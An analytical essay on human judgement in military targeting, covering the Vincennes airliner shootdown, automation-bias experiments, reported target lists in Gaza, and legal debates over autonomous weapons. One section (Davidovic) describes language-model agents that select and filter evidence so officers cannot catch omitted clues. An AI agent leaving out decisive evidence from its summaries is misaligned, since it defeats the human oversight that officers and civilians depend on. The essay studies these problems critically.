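Asaro's argument is stronger as a claim about who has to judge. A court would not replace its judge with software that accurately predicted her verdicts, because the defendant is entitled to a decision from someone who can be questioned about it. Showing that the software is accurate would not refute this version of the argument. Article 57 of the treaty gives it some support, because it places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and software cannot owe a duty under the treaty. But the article does not forbid these people to use a weapon that selects its own targets, and navies have relied on the Phalanx for decades. A supporter of such weapons can say that the commander made the human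 judgement when deciding where, when and against what to activate them. The dispute is then about timing, and whether a commander who approved a search area in the morning has made any judgement about a lorry that drives into it that evening.

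## What happens to an operator's judgement behind a screen and a recommendation

A rule that a person must make the decision is only useful if that person thinks about what the symbols on the display stand for. People can fail to do this without noticing. An operator with orders to report every marker that enters a circle can do so all night without considering whether the markers are aircraft, flocks of birds or faults in the radar. While she does this, she is much like Searle in his imaginary room, matching Chinese characters by shape. Unlike him, she could work out what her symbols stand for, if the system gives her the time and the means.

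### Hew's two conditions

Hew argues that a commander who applies rules to symbols by rote or from habit deserves no more praise or blame than a thermostat, because the rules explain what she does and she contributed nothing to them. His first condition for treating a commander as a moral agent is therefore that she works with what the symbols mean.

The second condition is that the operator can find out whether the symbols are correct. This matters most with sensors such as radar, which Hew calls object-inferencing because they show her only what an algorithm has inferred. He calls a plain video camera an extended human sensor. Adding recognition software makes the camera an object-inferencing sensor too, although the picture may remain available. If the software draws a box labelled "launcher" around a lorry, she can look inside the box, but if the display shows only a diamond, she has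 no picture to check. Hew would then require at least that she can check that the sensor is working, and that someone has tested it in similar conditions.

Hew compares this with Aristotle's view of ignorance. A drunk is to blame for not knowing what he is doing, because he could have stayed sober. A commander who could have checked her sensors and chose not to is likewise answerable for the result. Hew denies that she is a moral agent in that decision if the designers gave her no means of checking. Responsibility might then pass to the people who designed or authorised the system.

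The first condition is hard to apply because, as Hew concedes, nobody can see directly whether a commander is thinking about meanings. The second is more practical, since an inspector can examine a console and find out what its user can check. But it also has to account for time, because a captain who has four minutes can't use a radar test that takes ten.

### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

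On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter coming to attack them and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed the events from the ship's data tapes. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection of the airliner and the decision to fire. Captain Will Rogers knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes and had less than one minute to make the final decision. Meanwhile, one of his guns had jammed, and the ship was heeling in a hard turn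 to aim another. The aircraft did not answer radio warnings. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and American intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend.

Hew's first example concerns an identification system that sends a coded radio signal and gets an automatic reply from equipment on the aircraft. The Airbus gave a Mode III reply, which is usual for civilian aircraft. But an operator's set also showed one Mode II reply, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He announced that the aircraft was an F-14, and most of the people around him accepted the identification.

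The operator had selected the airliner on his display, so the replies appeared beside its symbol. But the set was receiving replies from an area around Bandar Abbas that he had chosen by hand, and this area did not move with the airliner. The display therefore combined the airliner's position with what was probably another aircraft's identity. Each may have been accurate on its own, but together they made the airliner look like an attacking fighter.

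The second example concerns the numbers that the ships' computers gave to each aircraft they tracked. According to Hew, the *Vincennes* first called the airliner 4474, while a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, called it 4131. When the computers merged the two tracks, they kept 4131, and 4474 passed to another aircraft. Rogers later asked, "What is 4474 doing?", meaning the aircraft coming towards him. At least one crew member seems to have typed in 4474 and read out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), by the director of the U.S. Navy's history office, identifies the other aircraft as an American jet approaching its carrier.

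The evidence for these accounts is uneven.

| What Rogers heard | What the inquiry established | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft gave a military reply | The Airbus did not send a Mode II reply | Where the reply came from |
| It was descending | It climbed steadily until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet | Why several people believed the opposite |
| It was not flying like an airliner | It was inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor, 3 or 4 miles off the centre line | How much this influenced the decision |

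The inquiry considered it plausible that the military reply came from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas and that atmospheric conditions carried the signal unusually far. Hew calls this plausible speculation, while Cox thinks an F-14 on the ground was the most likely source.

A reused track number would explain the reports of a descent, but that account comes from the captain's memoir and later studies. The US Department of Defense inquiry found instead that the *Vincennes* assigned 4131 to the airliner within seconds of detecting it, and could not satisfactorily explain the false reports. Its medical experts suggested that stress had led to "scenario fulfilment", in which people dismiss evidence they do not expect. Both explanations may be partly right. Retiring old track numbers would prevent mistakes caused by reuse, but not those caused by expectation.

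The inquiry's reviewers also disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that correcting any one of them would probably not have changed the decision, because the aircraft would still have been unidentified, silent and closing on a ship in combat. General George Crist, who headed American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. He pointed out that Rogers's air-defence adviser could have seen the true altitude on the console in front of him. The adviser testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with the men making the reports and thought them reliable.

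This testimony fits Hew's second condition better than his first, because the crew did attach a meaning to the symbols. They believed that a fighter was diving to attack them. Hew favours systems that help a crew ask whether a plausible story explains what the display shows, so that they can reject the display if none does. That morning the crew had a very plausible story, but it was false. A crew also needs to check its story against the readings, and the adviser had the correct number in front of him to do this.

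One attempt to check failed for more ordinary reasons. Cox writes that the officer coordinating air defence had a sailor look up the airline schedule, but the sailor did not find the flight. The room was dark, Dubai and Bandar Abbas were in different time zones, and the airliner had left 27 minutes late, so the sailor could not interpret the schedule in the time available.

David Carlson, the captain of the *Sides*, correctly concluded that the aircraft was not a fighter. He had aimed his ship's missile radar at it, expecting a fighter's pilot to react, and saw no reaction. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*, the contact had not behaved like a combat aircraft. But Carlson assumed that the more advanced *Vincennes* had better information than he did, so he kept his conclusion to himself.

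Better displays would not have fixed everything that went wrong. Cox also reports that the *Vincennes* had entered Iranian waters against standing orders, and that some officers blamed the captain's aggressiveness for getting the ship into the situation. The inquiry found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and its head recommended no disciplinary action.

### Trusting advice too much or too little

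Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. In an error of omission, an operator fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. In an error of commission, she acts on a machine's wrong advice. The opposite tendency, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that the machine is reliable.

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the *Vincennes* as a case of algorithm aversion, saying that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the answer. The official inquiry contradicts this. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types, and that people still had to make that decision. The system did record the altitude and the civilian reply correctly. The crew believed one misleading output and disregarded accurate ones, so the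 case is a poor example of general distrust of algorithms.

How far an operator should defer to a machine depends on how often each of them is right. Suppose she is right about 80% of objects, the machine is right about 90%, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree about whether a target is valid, either the machine is right and she is wrong, with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, or she is right and the machine is wrong, with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The machine is therefore right in about 69% of disagreements, and refusing to change her mind would be a mistake. If the machine were no more accurate than a coin toss, it would be right in only 20% of disagreements, and she should keep to her own judgement.

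These figures show which answer is more likely to be correct, but that isn't enough to decide whether to fire. If the machine labels an object a valid target and the operator disagrees, a 69% chance that the machine is right may still be well below the certainty that the law or her orders require.

An operator cannot easily learn how reliable a very good system is by watching it. If it makes one mistake in 200 recommendations and she reviews 20 a day, she will see a mistake about once every ten working days, and may not recognise it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that found more errors from automation bias when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving the machine may therefore make people worse at catching the mistakes that remain, although the total number of mistakes can still fall.

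### West Point cadets and random advice

Kahn and colleagues report the most direct military experiment on this problem. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. The public sample came from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, China and Russia.

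Each participant sorted pictures of aircraft into friendly and enemy by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds and then ten trials, with either ten or seven seconds for each trial. In the five easier trials, enough of the aircraft was visible to work out the answer. Participants gave an answer, usually received advice, and could then change their answer. The advice came from a supposed human analyst or a supposed AI, which the experimenters described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The experimenters randomised whether the advice was correct, so participants could not tell from either description how far to trust it.

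| | General public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Easier trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Estimated rate when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row is more useful for judging the risk because it covers only trials where the advice was wrong. It also adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and trust in AI, and the cadets still followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

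The figures for algorithm aversion are much less convincing. Kahn and colleagues report it in 45.1% of the public's trials and 44.4% of the cadets', and conclude that both groups rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. They say they analysed only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant. But the cadets' analysis covers 516 trials, which is almost exactly the number of easier trials in which cadets should have received any AI advice at all (236 cadets × 5 trials × 44%, or about 519). They also count people as following advice only if they changed their answer, so a cadet who answered correctly and then heard the AI agree appears to have been counted as rejecting correct advice. If so, the figures show little about distrust.

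The advice was also right only about half the time. A cadet who could identify three-quarters of the aircraft would have done best to ignore it, but the study would have recorded this as aversion whenever the advice was correct.

The cadets reportedly changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as "extensively tested", whether it was an AI or a person. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust. Relying on such descriptions is sensible if they are honest, but in this experiment the description carried no information. A manufacturer's brochure could similarly mislead an operator who responds to such a label.

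The study does not establish that military training made the cadets less likely than the public to follow wrong advice. Cadets differ from other young people in many ways besides training, and this group had volunteered for a small amount of course credit. They took part in 2025, and the public in 2022, before most people had much experience of chatbots. Knowledge of AI, trust in it and practice scores did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, so the study does not explain why the cadets were more resistant. One of its authors works at West Point.

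Kahn and colleagues describe the results from Horowitz and Kahn's full sample of 9,000 people as resembling the Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident and people with more become better calibrated. A short course on AI might therefore increase automation bias before further training reduces it. But only 25 people in the sample answered both questions about AI correctly, so there is little evidence about the most knowledgeable.

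Both groups gave their own answer before they saw any advice. Many real systems present the recommendation first, which could produce more automation bias than this experiment found. The task involved no bystanders or deaths, and participants did not have to judge whether a target was lawful. The experiment did not measure errors of omission.

### Target lists in Gaza

An officer has limited time to review a machine's recommendation and sees it in the form the system gives it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) warns that the way a system presents its recommendations can lead people to take them for granted. The question "Is there any reason not to approve?" puts a different burden on the reviewer from "What shows that this person is a fighter?", even if the file is the same. A list sorted by risk score suggests an answer before she opens the first entry.

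Israel's use of such lists in Gaza is the best-known case. Wood and colleagues summarise press reports, based mainly on interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, about a system called Lavender. It reportedly gave people risk scores based on patterns of phone calls and messages, social media connections and frequent changes of address, and flagged those with the highest scores for possible attack. A second system, Gospel, identified buildings and other structures from drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data.

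Some of these features can change meaning during a war. Frequent moves may suggest that a man is hiding, but families also move repeatedly to escape bombing. If civilians start moving as often as fighters, this feature no longer helps tell them apart, although it may still count toward the score. A reviewer who sees only the total cannot tell how much of it came from frequent moves.

Israel says that a human operator must always approve any lethal or destructive action. It has played down the software as a glorified Excel sheet. The software may be that simple, but even a spreadsheet can determine which names an officer considers and in what order. The approval requirement matters more, and its value depends on what the operator sees and does before approving.

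Citing a December 2024 investigation by The Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They attribute Lavender's use instead to the levels of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. On that account, the commanders' threshold mattered more than any one reviewer's haste, and training reviewers to resist automation bias would not have changed it.

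But both explanations could be true, because a lower threshold also makes reviewing harder. Suppose a strict threshold produces 500 names, of which 95% are valid targets, and a looser one produces 1,000, of which 85% are valid. The same reviewers would then have half as much time for each name, and 150 invalid names to find instead of 25. Neither the press reports nor Israel's response establishes how many mistakes reviewers caught.

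### The pace of strikes in Iran

Kahn and colleagues cite a March 2026 Bloomberg report that American forces used the Maven Smart System extensively in the war with Iran. The system reportedly delivered information to senior commanders within minutes, a process that had once taken hours or days. In earlier work by the army's 18th Airborne Corps, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

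Faster delivery need not mean a faster review. If a system saves three hours of copying coordinates between computers, commanders could spend some of that time examining the target, or they might use all of it to attack more targets. The reported smaller staff is a separate concern, because people who handle a file for routine reasons sometimes notice errors in it.

The number of strikes alone does not show which of these happened. At the 75 or so an hour reported at the start of the war, 12 or 13 reviewers working at once could have given each strike a ten-minute final review. Planners may also have examined many of the targets long before the war. To judge the reviews, an outsider would need to know how many people did them, how long each took, how old the information was and how often someone said no. The reports that Kahn and colleagues cite describe the system's speed but give none of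 these details.

### When the evidence arrives already interpreted

In the West Point experiment, participants could see the aircraft for themselves before receiving the AI's assessment. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) considers systems that also choose the evidence. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The systems are agents, in which a language model plans a task, uses tools such as databases and sensors, examines the results and continues until it reaches its goal.

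In one of her examples, a commander tells the agent that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and asks it to find out which. An older system could search only for things specified in advance. The agent could divide the request into smaller tasks and send a drone for another look. It might detect that three cameras had picked up a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothing. If radar put a truck's speed at 45 miles an hour and a camera put it at 38, the agent would decide whether both readings came from the same truck.

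Davidovic argues that such agents are useful because they take the initiative, interpret information, set their own smaller goals and remember earlier events. In her view, these features also transfer judgement from people to the agent. It decides which source to rely on, what the commander's request requires and when to consult a person. Because it remembers earlier events, it can also respond differently to two situations that look identical to the operator.

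She then proposes a standard that human judgement must, at a minimum, be a meaningful part of the explanation for why the force struck this target and not another. She argues that an officer's approval does not meet this standard if an agent chose and interpreted the facts. She compares the officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer gave her the evidence against him but left out the video that proved his alibi. Although the prosecutor signed the charge, the missing video explains the mistake.

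The missing evidence limits how many mistakes a reviewer can catch. Suppose an agent recommends 100 targets, of which 10 are invalid, and the original data contain a clue to each mistake. If the agent's summaries include only four of these clues, a reviewer who relies on the summaries can catch at most four mistakes. If she notices half the clues she sees, she will catch two. Reminding her to think critically might help her catch the other two, but not the six whose clues were left out.

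The operator's judgement still has an effect, since her rejection of two invalid targets explains why those two people or objects were not attacked. People also filter evidence for one another, as the Predator crew over Uruzgan did with the analyst's message. Davidovic could reply that in Uruzgan at least a person chose what to leave out. This matters for assigning responsibility, but the omission was no easier for the ground commander to discover than if an agent had made it.

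The argument therefore depends on whether the approving officer can see the original evidence. Davidovic thinks people cannot oversee these agents in real time, because the agents process too much data and change their plans as they work. This is persuasive for the whole flow of information, but an officer reviewing a single proposed strike might still be able to open the video and reports about one lorry. However, she can open only what the agent has linked to that lorry. If a report that a building has become a school is filed under an old address, she has no reason to search for it. Access to the original evidence would weaken Davidovic's conclusion, but the officer could still miss reports that the agent had not linked.

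Wood and colleagues, by contrast, think software that recommends targets is more likely to displace human judgement than software that processes intelligence, because the second kind still leaves the most important decision to a person. They acknowledge that both kinds can make the same mistakes. The distinction is useful when the processed intelligence leaves the decision open. A summary that reads "three lorries, one possibly carrying a launcher, from an unreliable source" gives an officer something to judge. If the summary reads "hostile rocket unit", the software has already made most of the recommendation, even if its makers describe it as only processing intelligence.

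Davidovic accepts that it is unclear how far militaries have gone in using such agents. Her main example of the task is Lattice, a system from the American company Anduril that combines data from many sensors, but she finds no public evidence that it relies on a language-model agent. She has better evidence of military intentions, since the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for agents in work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". She bases her claim that agents would do the task better than older systems on how the agents are built, and she reports no trial of their accuracy.

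### Designing displays that people can check

Reising, who co-wrote the 2006 NATO chapters on uninhabited vehicles, held that displays should fit the operator's mental model, her working picture of the task and how its parts fit together. The track numbers on the *Vincennes*, for example, were a poor fit. Rogers was thinking about an approaching aircraft, but on Hew's account the crew had to ask the computer about a number. A display that let him point to the aircraft, and kept the answer attached to it, would have matched the way he was thinking.

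The rule should apply to how an operator thinks about the task, not to what she currently believes. That morning the crew believed an F-14 was diving at them, and a display that fitted this belief would have made matters worse. They needed a display that made it obvious that the data contradicted their belief.

Crowe proposed something close to this after he and the defence secretary visited a mock-up of the Aegis control room. The captain's large screens could not show altitude as it changed, so he relied on what people told him. Crowe wanted the navy to look into marking each aircraft on those screens as ascending or descending, and to put vital information where the captain and his main assistants could see it without switching displays. He also wanted a senior officer to confirm important reports, particularly those that changed the crew's understanding of the situation just before firing.

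If the display had marked the airliner as ascending, everyone who could act on the shouted reports would have seen information that contradicted them. Correcting the false identification would have required a separate change, either showing the area from which the military reply came or warning the operator that the airliner had left that area. A general instruction to make the display clearer might have fixed neither fault.

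Davidovic proposes keeping some of the agents' controls in parts of the system that no language model interprets. For example, a fixed rule could require the agent to show an officer every report filed in the past year within 200 metres of a proposed target. This would sometimes produce a lot of irrelevant material, but it would prevent the agent from leaving out the report about the school by rating it unimportant. Davidovic also thinks militaries should stop treating human approval as the main safeguard where it cannot be effective, and put more effort into testing the agents and the teams that use them.

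There is less evidence that particular designs work. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective measures against automation bias encourage people to examine a system's output critically and verify it independently. Explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or take too much effort to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. For example, the message "flagged because of suspicious movement" might reassure a reviewer without giving her anything to check.

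Hew acknowledges that he has identified a hazard without showing that any measure removes it, and the official inquiry proposed its changes to Aegis without testing them. A force could test its own reviews during exercises by adding known invalid targets to the recommendations and counting how many the reviewers stop. The exercises would have to match the speed and workload of a real campaign. For some of these targets, the decisive evidence should be outside the summary, because a reviewer who catches every mistake visible on the screen may never look beyond it for others.

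## How the judgement can be divided between people and machines

A force can require a person to approve each target before the weapon fires, let the weapon fire unless the person supervising it intervenes, or have a person set the type of target, the search area and the duration and leave the machine to find the individual target. Militaries already use weapons for which nobody reviews every target. Planting invalid targets in an exercise would show how well officers review a machine's recommendations, but it would not settle whether a person has to review every target.

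| | A person approves each target | A person supervises and can stop the attack | A person sets the type, area and duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies context | The crew, analysts and commander, about this target | Planners beforehand, then the supervisor | Planners beforehand, about the whole area |
| When someone last checked it | Just before firing | At activation, and again if the supervisor has time | At activation, perhaps hours earlier |
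| What can change before impact | Whatever changes during the weapon's flight | Whatever the supervisor cannot see or notices too late | Anything in the area, and the orders themselves |
| If the person then does nothing | No attack | The attack goes ahead | The attack goes ahead |

### Approving each target

Suppose a crew wants to attack the lorry behind the barn, and its orders require someone to approve that particular lorry. Everyone involved can then gather context about that one lorry: an analyst can find out who owns the farm, and the crew can wait for the driver to lift the tarpaulin. After the final check, the only delay before impact is the weapon's flight time. If a missile takes 30 seconds to arrive, a child on a bicycle can travel more than 100 metres in that time. A crew guiding the missile with a laser may still be able to steer it into an empty field, but a crew whose missile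 guides itself may not.

In 2018, Larry Lewis of CNA, an American research institute that studies military operations, used experience from real operations to argue that human control of the trigger does not protect civilians by itself. The Uruzgan strike and the shooting down of the Iranian airliner both fit his argument, since people made every decision to fire. In Uruzgan, the person who approved the attack never received the analyst's message that the convoy was leaving the area, and a second approval at the end would have relied on the same incomplete account. People also have to be involved earlier, when someone decides what to search for, which reports to pass on and which places to protect.

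The finding does not show that control of the trigger is useless, because records seldom count the occasions when an operator held fire.

Human approval also affects which weapons count as autonomous. Under the definition states have been discussing at the United Nations, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages a target without human intervention. Some delegations fear that a military could escape this definition by having someone rubber-stamp each target the machine proposes. Sari would address this by defining selection broadly, to include all the work of narrowing down the candidates. Officials would then have to ask what the approving person had contributed, and a signature alone would not be enough.

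### Supervising a weapon that fires by default

According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), almost all autonomous weapons now have a supervisor who watches in real time and can intervene. Many of these weapons stay in one place. Most operate where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. They typically attack missiles, radars or warships.

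On a ship with an automatic gun, the captain supplies most of the context before switching the gun on, for example by keeping friendly aircraft out of its field of fire. The supervisor watches for anything the captain did not expect. If she hesitates over an incoming missile, the gun fires anyway, which protects the crew. The same default would be dangerous in a weapon that searches for lorries to attack, because the supervisor might be hesitating because she had noticed a problem.

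Suppose 12 munitions each find a possible target within the same minute, and the supervisor needs 20 seconds to examine each target, so she can examine only three in that minute. If each attack needs her approval, the other nine munitions have to wait. If she can only veto attacks, the other nine go ahead unexamined unless she stops them all.

Jamming can cut the link between a supervised weapon and its operator. If the weapon continues to attack, nobody is supervising it. If its designers made it stop attacking without a link, the enemy can disable it by jamming. A military therefore has to decide what the weapon will do without a link before it can judge how effective human supervision will be.

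### Leaving the machine to find the target

When the machine searches for its own target, people have to supply the context for every object it might encounter. Landmines are the oldest example, and the ICRC classes them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. Whoever lays a mine cannot know who will step on it or whether the war will be over by then.

Limits on area and time reduce how much can go wrong. Suppose a weapon searches a stretch of road for rocket launchers, four civilian lorries an hour drive past, and the weapon mistakes 1% of them for launchers. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it picks out at least one civilian lorry in *t* hours is

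1 − 0.99^(4*t*).

The chance of this mistake is about 2% after half an hour of searching, 10% after two and a half hours and 33% after ten hours. Searching a quieter road would lower it in the same way as a shorter search. In a stretch of sea with no civilian traffic, it would stay near zero however long the search lasted.

The calculation covers only changes that affect one object at a time. A ceasefire makes every launcher in the area an invalid target at once, including those the weapon recognises perfectly. Only a working link, a short mission or some automatic cut-off can then prevent an attack, and a smaller search area does not help.

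### Two weapons, two divisions of the work

Sari works out how people and machines share his four steps of verification in two configurations, which he models on Israeli weapons.

His first model is the Harpy, the munition that finds radars by their signals. Before launch, its operators set the area it will search and load a library of signals from hostile air-defence radars. According to one account Sari cites, its search time is 2.5 hours. If the target radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy abandons the attack.

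Sari's second configuration starts from the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that uses a camera and learned features to recognise its target. Normally, the pilot chooses a type of target and assigns each bomb a particular one. In 2019, its maker, Rafael, left it to the user's rules of engagement whether a bomb that failed to find its target could attack something else. Rafael described automatic selection of a second target as a possible upgrade. Sari imagines going further and sending such a weapon to search for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions nobody knows.

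| Part of verification | Harpy configuration | Configuration based on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People supply the signal library, and the weapon detects emissions | People supply the target profiles, and the weapon searches with its camera |
| Assessing reliability | People set the required match, and the weapon tests the signal | People set the required match, and the weapon tests what it sees |
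| Deciding legal status | People decide that this category of radar is a valid target | People decide which categories are valid targets |
| Confirming the individual target | The weapon finds a matching radar and attacks at once | The weapon classifies several objects, ranks them, and tracks one until impact |

The machine's part is larger in the second configuration for two reasons. First, the Harpy recognises a radar by its emissions, which define the category. A camera-guided weapon relies on learned features that stand in for the legally relevant ones, so its accuracy depends on how well the two match. Second, the camera-guided weapon must track the chosen object until impact, whereas the Harpy attacks as soon as it has confirmed a match.

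Sari sees a third problem if the weapon can adjust its own profiles or thresholds as it learns. Suppose people approved "self-propelled gun" as a category, and the weapon gradually widened it to include any large tracked vehicle with a long boom. A construction crane might then fit the category, even though people had approved only self-propelled guns.

In both configurations, nobody knows at activation which object the weapon will attack. Sari concludes that people cannot complete verification at that point, because the duty to verify concerns a particular object and there isn't one yet.

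The same problem affects proportionality. A commander cannot compare the expected harm to bystanders with the military advantage until she knows what the weapon will hit and who is nearby. A Harpy could correctly identify a hostile radar that stands beside a full school. The treaty's preference for whichever of two similar targets puts bystanders at less risk also cannot be applied until the weapon has found both.

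Sari describes three ways to deal with this. The weapon could send its findings to a person, who would make the remaining assessments, but this would slow the attack and require a communications link. The weapon could make those assessments itself, but he finds near-universal agreement that machines cannot yet make the value judgements that proportionality requires. Or designers could program the weapon to break off whenever it detected a risk to civilians. This option is the easiest to automate, but it protects only civilians the weapon can detect, and would miss a family asleep inside a building. Sari adds that a weapon that avoided every risk to civilian property would have few uses.

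### Whether people can make the legal assessment beforehand

The ICRC agrees with Sari that the user of such a weapon does not choose the individual target but, unlike Sari, concludes that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. Since no one intervenes after activation, they must make this assessment beforehand. They must establish that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for any change they could reasonably foresee.

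On this view, a commander who cannot make such an assessment must either narrow the mission or not activate the weapon. The ICRC therefore wants limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes. It would allow these weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and only with effective supervision and a way to switch them off. It would also prohibit weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It is particularly concerned about complex swarms and systems that continue learning after activation.

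Sari objects that if only people may perform any part of verification, and the last part cannot happen until the machine has found a target, then no autonomous weapon is ever lawful. A few scholars accept that conclusion, but neither the ICRC nor most states do. If that conclusion is wrong, a machine must be able to perform some of the verification. Sari finds nothing in Article 57 that forbids this. The article assigns the duty to verify to those who plan or decide on an attack, without specifying what instruments they may use.

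The ICRC could reply that a commander can verify a whole group of targets without knowing which one the weapon will hit. If every object that could trigger the weapon in a stretch of deep ocean is an enemy submarine, then the one it attacks is too. This reasoning is sound, and it fits the ICRC's example of a weapon that responds to the signature of a type of military submarine. But the commander still depends on the weapon not being triggered by a merchant ship. Sari would say the machine is doing part of the verification, while the ICRC could say the weapon is working as the commander had established it would.

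The two descriptions make little practical difference for the submarine, but they matter more for a weapon searching for utility lorries that enemy soldiers have taken over. The ICRC says such a weapon would carry a high risk of attacking similar lorries full of fleeing civilians. It would rule out the mission because people cannot assess every lorry in advance. Sari would allow it if the machine could verify each lorry to the standard the law requires of people. His approach would therefore permit more missions as recognition software improves, while the ICRC's limits on targets would not change.

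Sari also thinks a machine can apply the rule on doubt by holding fire when its confidence is too low. This works only for some kinds of doubt. A recognition score may reflect doubt about whether an object is a launcher, but not doubt about whether the launcher's crew has just surrendered. To apply the rule fully, the machine would also need evidence about the crew, and would have to detect when that evidence was missing.

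He argues that attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, so if people could feasibly do part of the work more reliably than the machine, the law requires them to do it, other things being equal. He considers full delegation lawful only when the machine can meet the required standard and the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. He accepts that human checking may sometimes be so slow that the military advantage disappears.

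This exception could become very large, because a military that buys weapons without a data link can always claim that human checking was not feasible once the weapons were in the air. One answer, which Sari notes in the work of the legal scholar William Boothby, is to judge feasibility when the commander chooses the weapon. The commander should then send a crewed mission if it could verify the target and an autonomous one could not.

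### Limits by place, by target and by task

The philosopher Nathan Wood, who also co-wrote the paper on opaque systems, argues that the principle of distinction limits the use of autonomous weapons without prohibiting them. This is plausible because an artillery shell cannot tell a soldier from a farmer either, yet gunners can use it lawfully because they choose where it lands. Similarly, a weapon that recognises only tanks, and does so unreliably, might be lawful to use in a desert where every vehicle belongs to the enemy but unlawful to use on a motorway.

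The ICRC reasons in much the same way about attacks on objects. It would consider an attack indiscriminate if a weapon sent against troop carriers could foreseeably be triggered by civilian vehicles, even if the weapon was lawful elsewhere. But it would go further than Wood's argument requires, by restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, because their status is more stable than that of a civilian bus, which may carry troops in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon.

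The ICRC also wants a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Even a combatant's status can change in seconds, and the signs are hard to interpret. A soldier putting down his rifle to surrender may move much like one about to raise it. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium treat waving a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to negotiate. This disagreement weakens Trabucco and Heller's suggestion that a machine need only recognise a white flag or raised hands.

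This difficulty remains even in an area without civilians. A valley may contain only enemy soldiers when the weapon arrives, but an hour later some of them may be wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC argues that using such weapons in large numbers could amount to fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, which the law prohibits. An artillery barrage can also kill a soldier who is about to surrender, but these weapons can keep searching for him after he has put down his rifle.

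The proposed ban would make some positions harder to defend. Soldiers in an isolated outpost might want a supervised gun that fires automatically when a large enemy force attacks at night. The ICRC's wording would prohibit this "in all circumstances", even if the outpost had no civilians nearby and was about to be overrun. The ban would also allow an autonomous weapon to target a tank with four people inside, but not a soldier walking next to it. The tank is easier to classify, which can justify the difference, but its crew can surrender too, and the weapon may be unable to detect this.

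The ICRC's other arguments do not depend on how well a machine recognises surrender. It fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire weapons designed to hunt people. It also notes that states first tried restricting landmines, and many later agreed to ban the kind that a person triggers. These are stronger reasons for a ban than the claim that machine recognition has a permanent limit, which nobody has demonstrated.

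The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini propose that the required human control should vary with the weapon and its task. A person might have to approve each target for a drone over a village, but only supervise a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. They want human control to catch errors, keep someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives, so a machine with a very low error rate would satisfy only the first of these aims.

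Their approach suits the evidence better than a single rule for all weapons, because an operator needs very different amounts of context for a missile and a lorry. Sari quotes a similar distinction from Amoroso's own work. Amoroso thinks planners can settle proportionality in advance only for non-loitering weapons on deliberate missions.

It is hard to decide which rule applies to a weapon with several settings. If a user's policy determines whether a SPICE-type bomb can choose a second target, approving the bomb once will not settle how much control it needs. The rule would have to apply to the settings for each mission, and somebody would have to record those settings before launch.

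### Certification and rules fixed in advance

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former U.S. Navy fighter pilot, doubts that requiring human control in the final moments makes attacks safer. People under time pressure make many mistakes, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. In 2019 she proposed replacing "meaningful human control" with meaningful human certification. People would test a weapon rigorously before it was used, and approve it only if it outperformed humans at the same task.

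This moves the human judgement to a point where people have time for it. Engineers can repeat a test, check how the weapon responds to decoys and ambulances, and discuss the results for weeks. If they find an error, they can correct it in every copy of the weapon.

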